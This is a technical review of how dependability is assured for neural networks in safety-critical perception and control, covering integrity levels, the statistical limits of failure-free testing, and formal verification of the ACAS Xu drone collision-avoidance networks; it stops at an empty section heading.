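# Dependability of supervised neural networks in safety-critical perception and decision making

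## What supervised networks do in safety-critical systems and what dependability requires

A supervised neural network is a computer program that learns a task from inputs that engineers have labelled with the correct outputs. An algorithm adjusts the program's numerical settings until its outputs come close to the labels. Such networks are now the usual way to find objects in camera images. Developers also propose them, and some sectors already use them, for tasks in which an error can kill, such as detecting a pedestrian, choosing an evasive turn for an aircraft or recognising that a hospital patient is getting worse.

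A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Software has run in such systems for decades, including flight controls, trains and reactor shutdown systems. Regulators accept it based on methods designed for programs that people write line by line, and those methods don't suit trained networks well. In most sectors, it is unsettled whether developers can still show that a network is dependable enough, and the answer varies considerably between uses.

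### Supervised training

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The whole network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and w is the set of all the weights. A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), a review of how engineers check learned components in cars.

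Training starts from N labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). For a pedestrian detector, xᵢ is a camera image and yᵢ might be the set of boxes that a person has drawn around the pedestrians in it. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output lies from the label, and training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The algorithm computes how L would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times. Engineers usually freeze the weights after training, so the deployed product keeps running with the same w.

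A network with enough weights can reach a low training loss by reproducing its examples almost perfectly and still make errors on new ones. Generalisation is how well a network performs on inputs it was not trained on. To estimate it, engineers hold back some labelled examples as a test set and count the errors there. The estimate holds for inputs that come from the same source as the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test the network and the data it meets in use. Examples include snow on roads that were dry in the training images, a new make of camera, or a hospital with older patients. After a shift, the test score may be a poor guide to performance. Developers therefore state an operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and users the system is intended for. Even a street that meets every stated condition can contain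 something that appeared in no training image.

Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, compares training a neural network with conventional programming, using a marine engine as the example. A conventional engineer works out the physical processes, derives equations and programs a simulation, in principle without ever running an engine. With a network, the engineer records data from a real engine and trains the model to reproduce the relationships in the data, so the program contains no explicit statement of the physics that someone could check.

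### Perception functions and decision functions

Automated control usually runs as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. A perception function turns sensor data or records into a description of the situation, and a decision function turns that description into an action or a recommendation. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automatic emergency braking as an example. The perception stage lists the surrounding cars and cyclists with their positions, outlines and motion. The planning stage, which is more often conventional software, then decides whether to override the driver and brake. Errors in the list can hurt people, because the car may hit someone who is missing from it or brake hard in traffic for a "ghost" object that does not exist.

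*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) examines a learned decision function that predicts motion on highways. The network takes 84 numbers describing the car's own recent speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the state of the road. It outputs a probability distribution over sideways speed and forward acceleration, which indicates whether changing lane or accelerating is feasible.

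The two kinds of function give an assurance engineer different problems. Each of the predictor's 84 inputs has a defined meaning, so an engineer can write a rule about them, such as one that forbids suggesting a large speed to the left when a vehicle is alongside on the left. An engineer can't write the corresponding rule for a pedestrian detector because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, which is a large part of why developers turned to learning for perception.

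### Dependability and integrity levels

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". Under this definition, a system that happens never to fail is still not dependable if nobody has good grounds for confidence in it. The paper's second definition, which is easier to use as a test, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

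Dependability has several attributes. Reliability is continuity of correct service, and availability is readiness to provide it. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system improperly, and maintainability means that the system can be repaired and modified. Security, in this scheme, combines availability, integrity and confidentiality. The attributes can conflict, as when a driverless train stops whenever its camera image is doubtful, which may make it very safe but rarely available.

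Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish faults, errors and failures. A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system delivers incorrect service. For an emergency braking system, a pedestrian missing from the internal list is an error, and it becomes a failure if the car then does not brake. Engineers can often trace an error in ordinary software to a faulty line of code, but a network's fault may lie in the choice of images, the labels or the way training set the weights, and there may be no single place to repair.

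Industries decide how dependable a function must be by grading it according to how bad a failure would be. The grade, called the integrity level, sets how much rigour the developers must apply.

In aviation, engineers follow the ARP 4754 guideline to analyse every function of the aircraft and assign it a design assurance level (DAL), from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic down to E. A companion standard, DO-178, governs the software. The best-known number in the field applies to level A, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give this figure, note that it excluded software faults, and defend it as reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating at this rate over a 30-year life would have about a one in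 ten chance of a single such failure, and an airliner has many critical systems.

Car makers use the standard ISO 26262, which defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. According to Borg and colleagues, analysts assign a level to a function by combining how often people are exposed to the hazard, how well a driver could control it and how severe the harm would be. The level determines which development and verification practices the team must apply, with the strictest at D. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

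Rail and industrial machinery use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, from the general standard IEC 61508. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and SIL 4 to fewer than 10⁻⁸. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is one failure in ten demands at SIL 1 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4. Individual projects can set stricter limits. Littlewood and Strigini cite a safety-critical processor for urban trains with a required failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour, a thousandth of the aviation figure.

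Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found no numerical limit on failure in three general frameworks for AI: the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. A developer who wants a numerical limit has to take it from the sector's own safety standards.

### Conventional assurance and where a network breaks it

Engineers assure conventional safety software in a series of steps, each producing documents that the next one uses. Emergency braking is again the example.

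The work begins with hazard analysis, in which a team lists and rates the things that could go wrong for the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian or braking for no reason on a motorway. Using a neural network changes little at this stage, because the hazards concern the car and the people around it.

Next the team writes requirements that would prevent the hazards and refines them, component by component, until a programmer can implement them. This is difficult for perception tasks. For example, "Detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" leaves open whether a child behind a parked car, a person on a scooter or a figure on a poster counts as a pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues argue that the real specification for a learned component combines written rules with the training data, and that the knowledge in the data stays implicit. A gap or a wrong label in the data is therefore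 a mistake in the specification, and reviewers who read only the documents will not see it.

Programmers write code from the requirements, and reviewers check that every requirement leads to some code and every piece of code serves a requirement. A network contains ordinary code that multiplies and adds, and reviewers can trace that code. But the weights determine the behaviour that matters, and each weight affects a great many outputs, so no single weight or line of code implements "detect pedestrians". Source code review therefore cannot check this behaviour, as Borg and colleagues observe.

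Testing comes last, and engineers measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For the most critical software, they usually use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires testers to make every decision in the code come out both true and false and to show that each condition in it can change the outcome by itself. Cheng and colleagues show that this measure is not meaningful for neural networks. If the neurons use a smooth function such as the arctangent, the program contains no branches, and a single test case achieves full coverage. If they use ReLU, every neuron is a branch, and the number of possible branch combinations doubles with each neuron. A network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 10⁹⁰). Testers could still make each neuron take both branches, but they would leave nearly all the combinations untested.

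Training adds a further difficulty because networks trained on the same data can behave differently. Cheng and colleagues trained motion predictors of several sizes on one data set that contained no examples of the dangerous manoeuvre. They then used formal verification, which mathematically proves a property for every input in a stated range, to find the greatest sideways speed each network could suggest with a vehicle alongside on the left. The results ranged from 0.47 to 2.1 metres per second, with no clear pattern by size. This suggests that keeping dangerous examples out of the training data does not guarantee a safe network. For the largest network the search timed out, and after about three hours of computing they could prove only that the speed would stay below 3 metres per second.

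Rueß and Burton describe the mismatch more broadly, writing that traditional safety engineering relies on a responsible person to fall back on, deterministic behaviour, a well-defined operating context and a complete specification before operation starts. Deterministic behaviour is less of an obstacle for frozen networks than for systems that keep learning in use, since fixed weights give the same output for the same input. The other three requirements remain obstacles. An emergency brake has to act faster than a person can take over, and developers use learning precisely where they cannot describe the surroundings in advance.

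The conventional method is imperfect too. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash on record is attributable to a failure of software certified under DO-178, but this is true only if "failure" is defined narrowly. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Avižienis and colleagues would also count this as a failure, because their definition includes cases where the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for.

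Following good practice does not guarantee that software meets its target failure rate. Under IEC 61508, developers of software for a given SIL apply a list of recommended methods, and Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, note as an oddity that they need not demonstrate the corresponding failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target.

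### What failure-free testing can show

If nobody can interpret a network's weights, an alternative is to treat it as a black box, run it for a long time and count failures, but a simple calculation shows that this approach is unpromising.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli modeled a program that handles K inputs per hour, each with a small, independent probability p of causing a failure. The probability of running for n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)^(Kn). For small p, this is very nearly e^(−λn), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

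Now suppose a tester has run the system for n hours and seen no failure. A high failure rate would make such a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the clean record would have had a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, a thousand hours without failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.003 per hour, or one failure in about 330 hours. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to 0.0046 per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

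Testing many copies at once shortens the wait. Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected time to the first failure is still 114 years, and they thought the cost of such equipment would rarely allow more than ten copies. A car maker with a million vehicles on the road could collect 3 billion hours if each car were driven for 3,000 hours. But it would get that evidence only after selling the cars and exposing the public to the risk, and the evidence would be valid only while the software stayed the same.

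Functions that act rarely need less testing. For an on-demand function at SIL 4, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, 30,000 demands without failure are enough, and a laboratory may well be able to stage them. The test time also depends heavily on how often inputs arrive. With a requirement of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission and a tenth of a second to test each input, Butler and Finelli get an expected test time of more than a million years for a system that processes ten inputs per second, and 1.3 years for one that processes a single input per day. Camera perception is closer to the faster system. An error-free test on 10,000 images bounds the error rate at 3 in 10,000. A camera that delivers ten images per second produces 36,000 in an hour, so the bound allows about eleven errors every hour. Most would do no harm, since the next image may be processed correctly and there may be nobody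 in the road. Even so, eleven errors per hour is about ten orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁹ per hour, and something other than the test score has to cover that gap.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same answer with Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a degree of belief and updates it. A tester who starts in complete ignorance and then sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without failure. To believe in a median life of a billion hours, the tester has to see a billion hours without failure, or start with strong beliefs and be able to justify them.

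All of this holds only under assumptions, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that they must hold exactly:

- **Independent trials.** The outcome of one run must not depend on earlier runs, so the system has to start each time from a defined state. Successive video images, which show nearly the same scene, are not independent trials.
- **An unchanged system.** The failure rate must stay constant. If engineers retrain a network after a failure, every weight may move, and the count of failure-free hours should strictly begin again at zero.
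- **The same conditions as in use.** The inputs in the test must have the same distribution as the inputs in service, "identical" and not merely similar. Distribution shift breaks this assumption directly.
- **Perfect detection of failures.** Testers must notice every failure. A perception network that overlooks a pedestrian leaves no mark in its own log, so someone needs an independent record of what was really there.

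These conditions are easy to violate without knowing it. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Hours of operation logged with good GPS reception would have been no evidence of how the program would perform in a place without it.

Fixing faults as they appear does not overcome the limit either, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in data on some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A network on the road would probably show a similar pattern, since common situations make up most of the training set and each unusual one appears very rarely.

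Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, granted that fast, cheap computers now make very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence in the results still depends on whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is itself correct. Fidelity is a serious worry for a camera network, since simulated images differ from real ones in ways that may affect the network but go unnoticed by people. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a conclusion that some engineers had drawn from their work, that because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, it must be right to certify software without such a demonstration. They would prefer regulators to say openly how much confidence they have and to treat the remaining doubt as a political question of acceptable risk.

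According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while another part acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Expensive analyses have not solved this problem either. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told a workshop that analyses claiming to show accidents are as improbable as the authorities require are often wrong, and that dishonesty is not the main reason.

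### Attempts to assure learned software since 1988

Engineers ran into most of these problems before networks were good enough to be worth certifying. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, written for NASA, Rushby (1988) discussed expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. NASA was considering them as aids for pilots. His main complaint was that such programs generally had no requirements, so users might not notice a failure because they did not know what the correct output should have been. He also warned that very similar inputs could produce very different outputs, which makes it risky to extrapolate from test cases.

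Rushby proposed splitting the requirement in two. Desired competency describes how well the system ought to perform, usually by comparison with a human expert, and may have to stay vague. Minimum competency states how badly it may perform, and can often be exact. His example was a program that plans the loading of military transport aircraft. Nobody can define the best loading plan, but one can require that the aircraft's centre of gravity stay within the allowed range, and check that it does. The distinction is still useful for the motion predictor, whose rule about the vehicle on the left is in effect a minimum competency requirement. It helps much less with perception, because even the minimum requirement, not to miss a pedestrian, depends on the missing definition of a pedestrian.

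By 1996 the ship classification society Lloyd's Register expected clients to bring it safety-related products containing neural networks, and it commissioned Paven's thesis to find out how to assess them. Paven found no established method. He wrote guidelines for assessors that followed the life of a network from specification and data collection to training and testing, and tried them on two case studies, one of them on detecting sleep disorders. He left out networks that act as controllers, because the open questions were too hard for the time available. In practice, he noted, live applications more often used a network inside a conventional controller, as a model of the engine or plant. Engineers could therefore use a network while leaving the control decisions to software they could analyse.

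Automated driving revived interest in the subject. In 2017, Cheng and colleagues proposed new ways to meet the aims of conventional certification. Engineers would trace individual neurons to the features that activate them instead of tracing requirements to code, use formal analysis instead of coverage tests, and validate the data as part of validating the specification. In their own trial, they could only partly relate neurons to features, and the proofs took hours on networks far smaller than those used for vision. In workshops that Borg and colleagues held for their 2019 review, automotive experts in Sweden confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. The review recommends that car makers learn from aerospace and put a "safety cage" around the network, a simpler component that keeps the network's outputs within safe limits.

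In this literature, developers either harden the network until it is trustworthy enough to carry the safety function, or add a conventionally engineered channel to supervise it so that safety no longer depends on the network. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) surveyed the first strategy in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*. From 885 publications they kept 43 in which a network was responsible for safety or which dealt directly with preparing one for that role, and in these they found ten recurring challenges and 54 methods for meeting them. The number of methods, with no agreed selection among them, suggests that the field is still some way from a standard. Under the second strategy, a supervisor that intervenes too often takes away the performance for which developers wanted the network. In perception, a supervisor simple enough to analyse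 may also be unable to tell whether the network has missed a person.

The obstacles have changed less than the networks have. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, October 2026) lists traceability, representative data, tests under changed conditions, human oversight and a deterministic fallback among what aerospace applications still need before operational use, however well the model performs.

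### Where networks are proposed or used

Progress differs widely between sectors. The table's entries for ships and industrial machinery date from 1996 and mainly show how long the interest has existed. The nuclear entry concerns conventional software and gives the standard that a network would have to meet.

| Sector | Function | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Perception, detecting and avoiding other aircraft, guidance and control | Proposed; Neophytides describes the barriers to operational use as of October 2026 |
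| Road | Recognising road users, emergency braking, automated driving | Driver assistance and driverless taxis in service; a statistical certificate for a braking network is a proof of concept (Levy and Perl, 2026) |
| Rail | Detecting obstacles ahead of driverless trains | Proposed |
| Medicine | Diagnosis and warning from images and patient records | In use; Levy and Perl count medical diagnostics among the present uses of AI in 2026 |
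| Nuclear plants | Shutting down a reactor on demand | Conventional software; limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per demand for a proposed British reactor (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) |
| Ships | Modelling engines for monitoring and control | Pilot studies for naval vessels in 1996 (Paven) |
| Industrial machinery | Modelling a process for its controller | In live use by 1996, mostly inside conventional controllers (Paven) |

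## Choosing evasive turns for drones: the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend. Its planned successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. The version for drones and other uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead. Researchers have proposed a set of small neural networks to choose these turns, and an early prototype has become one of the most popular test cases for mathematically proving properties of neural networks.

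Engineers already know the prototype's correct output for every input on a fine grid, which is not the case for a pedestrian detector. The prototype is therefore a good test of how much can be proved about a neural network when specifying its correct behavior is not the obstacle.

### A decision table compressed into 45 networks

Once a second, the system reads seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which is zero if they are flying at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. The system then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, which leaves the course unchanged, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong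 turn is 3.

Engineers did not write rules for choosing among these advisories, and they did not collect examples from recorded flights. They described the encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities and earns a reward or a penalty. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain the method for two open-source relatives of ACAS X, which they built because parts of the real family were not public. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. The model penalises near-collisions, but also alerts and changes of direction, since a system that alerts constantly is of little use. A computer then fills a table with a score Q(s, a) for every state s and advisory a, repeating this update until the scores settle:

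Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in the next second, the sum runs over all next states, and γ is a discount factor. An advisory's score is its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best scores available in the next states. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score.

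The ACAS Xu table is too big for the aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw output of this calculation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, the table exceeded 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. The prototype replaces the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network covers one of the five previous advisories combined with one of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. It takes the other five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons.

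The table's entries serve as the training labels. The goal is for the network to pick the same advisory as the table. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore used a loss function that penalizes scoring the best advisory too low, or another advisory too high, at least 40 times as heavily as an error of the same size in the harmless direction. Even so, their networks matched the table's advisory only 97.9% of the time for HCAS and 94.9% for VCAS.

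Most networks have no such table to check them against, only scattered examples. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that even a full specification does not ensure that training will meet it. Flying the networks was a serious idea for a time. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) reported in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then exploring the 45-network version.

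### How Reluplex proves a property

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, the first tool that could prove useful properties of networks this size. One such property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that meets this condition but still produces the forbidden output. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

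The search is for values that satisfy many constraints at once. The network's weights give linear equations, and the limits on the inputs and outputs give linear inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, solves such systems efficiently. It cannot handle ReLUs directly, because max(0, x) is not linear, but each ReLU can be split into two linear cases, active (the output equals x) and inactive (the output is 0). A solver could try every combination of cases, but 300 neurons have far too many combinations, as with test coverage.

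Reluplex puts off these case splits for as long as it can. It allows a neuron's input and output to disagree for a while and repairs the disagreement later. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see this. The first neuron receives the input x, the second receives −x, and the output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals x when x lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. The solver starts with every value at 0 and proceeds as follows:

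1. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output no longer equals the sum of the two neurons' results, so the solver raises the first neuron's result to 0.5.
3. This result does not match the sum entering the neuron, which is still 0, so the solver raises that sum to 0.5.
4. The sum does not match the input, so the solver sets the input to 0.5. The sum entering the second neuron becomes −0.5, and its result correctly stays at 0.

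Every constraint now holds, so the solver has found a valid input without splitting any ReLU. On the ACAS Xu networks, it splits a neuron only after five failed repairs. It also keeps tightening the limits on every value. If a neuron's input sum cannot be negative within these limits, the neuron must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons settled all the others.

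Verification can still be very slow in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one can be very hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − x means "not x", and 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) equals 1 exactly when at least one of x and y is 1. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, so a fast general verifier could also quickly decide whether some combination of true and false values makes a given formula true. No known method does that quickly for every formula.

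Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory. The table lists seven of the ten.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 | 23 hours |
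| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The remaining three properties concerned one network each, and Reluplex proved all of them in about 83 hours.

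Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, accordingly count 36 of the 45 networks as unsafe, since each violates at least one property that applies to it. This count overstates the problem, because nearly all of it comes from the second row of the table, and Katz and colleagues say that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The written property was more at fault here than the networks were, which was not true of the violation in the last row.

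Someone has to think of each property before a tool can check it. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a way to generate properties automatically. They grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advisories into clusters and used Reluplex to check whether the network gives the same advisory throughout each cluster's region. They proved this for 125 regions and ruled out particular wrong advisories for another 52. They also found inputs for which the network advised a strong right turn when the correct advisory was "clear of conflict".

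Rounding errors could also make a proof from Reluplex wrong, because the program uses ordinary computer arithmetic to run fast enough. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

### How far verification tools reach

Reluplex was a big advance when it appeared. Earlier specialised tools could handle networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours. The best solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

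Many later tools are faster because they are not exact. They calculate a range that certainly contains every possible output but may be wider than the true one. If the whole range is acceptable, the property is proved. If part of the range is unacceptable, the result does not show whether the network is unsafe or the range is merely too wide.

This trade-off still affects every tool. An August 2026 review by Christensen and colleagues cites a comparison of methods on collision avoidance networks, which found none that could both settle every question and scale to large networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) warn that the tools can be difficult to apply to large, complex networks, citing the results of the 2021 international verification competition. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts Reluplex to the convolutional networks used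 for images, still cites the ACAS Xu proofs as the sign that the technique may work on networks in practical use. A network of 300 neurons is still a standard example nine years later, though the networks that process camera images are far larger.

### From a single advisory to a whole encounter

Proving all ten properties would not show that the networks prevent collisions, because each property concerns one output at one moment. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks". For example, if the network never answers "clear of conflict" to an intruder straight ahead, the drone will turn, but it might turn too late or in the wrong direction, and the advisories in the following seconds might undo the turn.

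Proving that aircraft stay apart requires closed-loop verification, which models how the aircraft move, how each advisory changes the situation, and how each new situation produces another advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer did this forwards in time for HCAS and VCAS. They divided the possible situations into small cells and used a verification tool to list every advisory the network might give somewhere in each cell. From this they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the step. The system is safe if the set of reachable cells stops changing before it includes a near mid-air collision, defined as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

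For HCAS, this took 74 million cells, 14.8 billion queries to the verification tool and 227 hours of processor time. The analysis proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart if the intruder flies in a straight line at 185 feet per second and the drone flies at 200 feet per second and turns exactly as advised.

When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed those assumptions to allow small deviations in the turn rates, they could no longer exclude a collision, and they had to build a new version of HCAS that alerts more often. The proof failed again with position errors of up to 5% of the distance, because in many cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn and might alternate between them until the aircraft met. The proof for VCAS held under larger deviations but failed when the pilot took three seconds to respond, because the network kept reversing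 its advice. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof. Early attempts to prove safety for two equally fast aircraft also failed. None of these failures shows that a collision would happen, since the method overestimates what the aircraft can reach.

Clavière and colleagues applied forward analysis to the prototype ACAS Xu networks, for two aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second. In about 12 days of computing, they proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting positions. The proportion fell to around 75% when the intruder approached from the left or right. They suggest using the results to map the proved regions, so that the drone can switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a region not proved safe.

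### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran worked backward from every possible near-collision to find what could have led to it. If no chain of events leads back to a normal start, the system is safe.

Their assumptions make the networks' task easier. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory exactly and at once. Real encounters are harder, but a failure under these conditions can't be blamed on intruder manoeuvres, sensor error, or the drone's response to the advisories.

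The method avoids reasoning about neurons altogether. Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, which leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so they could simply run the network on each one. They divided the near-collisions into 4 blocks of position, 11 ranges of drone speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for whether the aircraft are level or changing relative height. This gives 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program carries out these steps:

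1. It calculates exactly where both aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn that the drone was making.
2. It runs the networks on those earlier states and keeps only the states in which a network would really have ordered that turn.
3. It repeats both steps from the states that remain. If none remain, no path leads to this collision. If the chain reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

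Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they made the grid finer and tried again. They prove that this process must end with either a proof for the rounded system or a real counterexample for the original one.

It found real counterexamples, usually in less than a minute. In one, the drone is flying at 140 feet per second when an intruder approaches at 1,113. The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. A system with a longer range might have prevented this.

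A tail chase is more worrying. The drone is flying at 114 feet per second and has already left the path of a much faster intruder coming up from behind. The advisory is "clear of conflict" for several seconds, but while the intruder is still more than ten miles behind, it changes to a weak right turn, and the network keeps the drone turning. Over the next 54 seconds the drone turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the two pass about 250 feet apart. This near miss would not have happened if the drone had ignored the system.

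The intruder in this example flies at about 650 knots, which is within the prototype's training range but above the 600-knot limit that Christensen and colleagues give for the ACAS Xu standard. That could be a reason to discount this counterexample, but not another in which the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second, or about 230 knots. Shortly before that near-collision, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the drone and its measured direction changes from −180 to +180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump in the angle is the likely cause. Christensen and colleagues suspect the same problem in HCAS and propose giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which do not jump.

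Since many of the failures involved a slow drone, Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ones. They succeeded for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a large server. The proof is of little practical use for drones, since 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners usually cruise. They found another real counterexample at 964 feet per second. The proof also covers only the system with rounded inputs, and the original networks could still behave differently between the grid points. A developer could close this gap by building the rounding into the product.

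### Comparison with random simulation

Developers had tested the networks before anyone attempted these proofs. An earlier evaluation simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near-collision at about one in 10,000. Bak and Tran note that one cannot tell from such a figure whether the noise or the system caused a given collision. The usual measure also compares the total number of near-collisions with and without the system, so a system can score well even if it causes some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

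To see whether simulation would have found their counterexamples, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under their own idealised assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch found 17 unsafe paths on average, or about one in 90,000 encounters. When the relative height was changing, the average was 0.07 per batch. At that rate, a developer who ran a single batch would have about a 93% chance of finding no unsafe paths. By the calculation in the previous section, finding none in 1.5 million encounters shows at 95% confidence only that fewer than two encounters in a million are unsafe.

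The simulations were also misleading about which speeds are dangerous. In 150 million random level encounters, every unsafe path had an intruder faster than 927 feet per second and a drone slower than 453. The backward search found level near-collisions outside those limits, one with an intruder at 390 feet per second and another with a drone at 882. The simulated encounters were spread evenly over all speeds and angles, unlike real traffic, so the counts are not estimates of the risk in service.

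### Correcting the output

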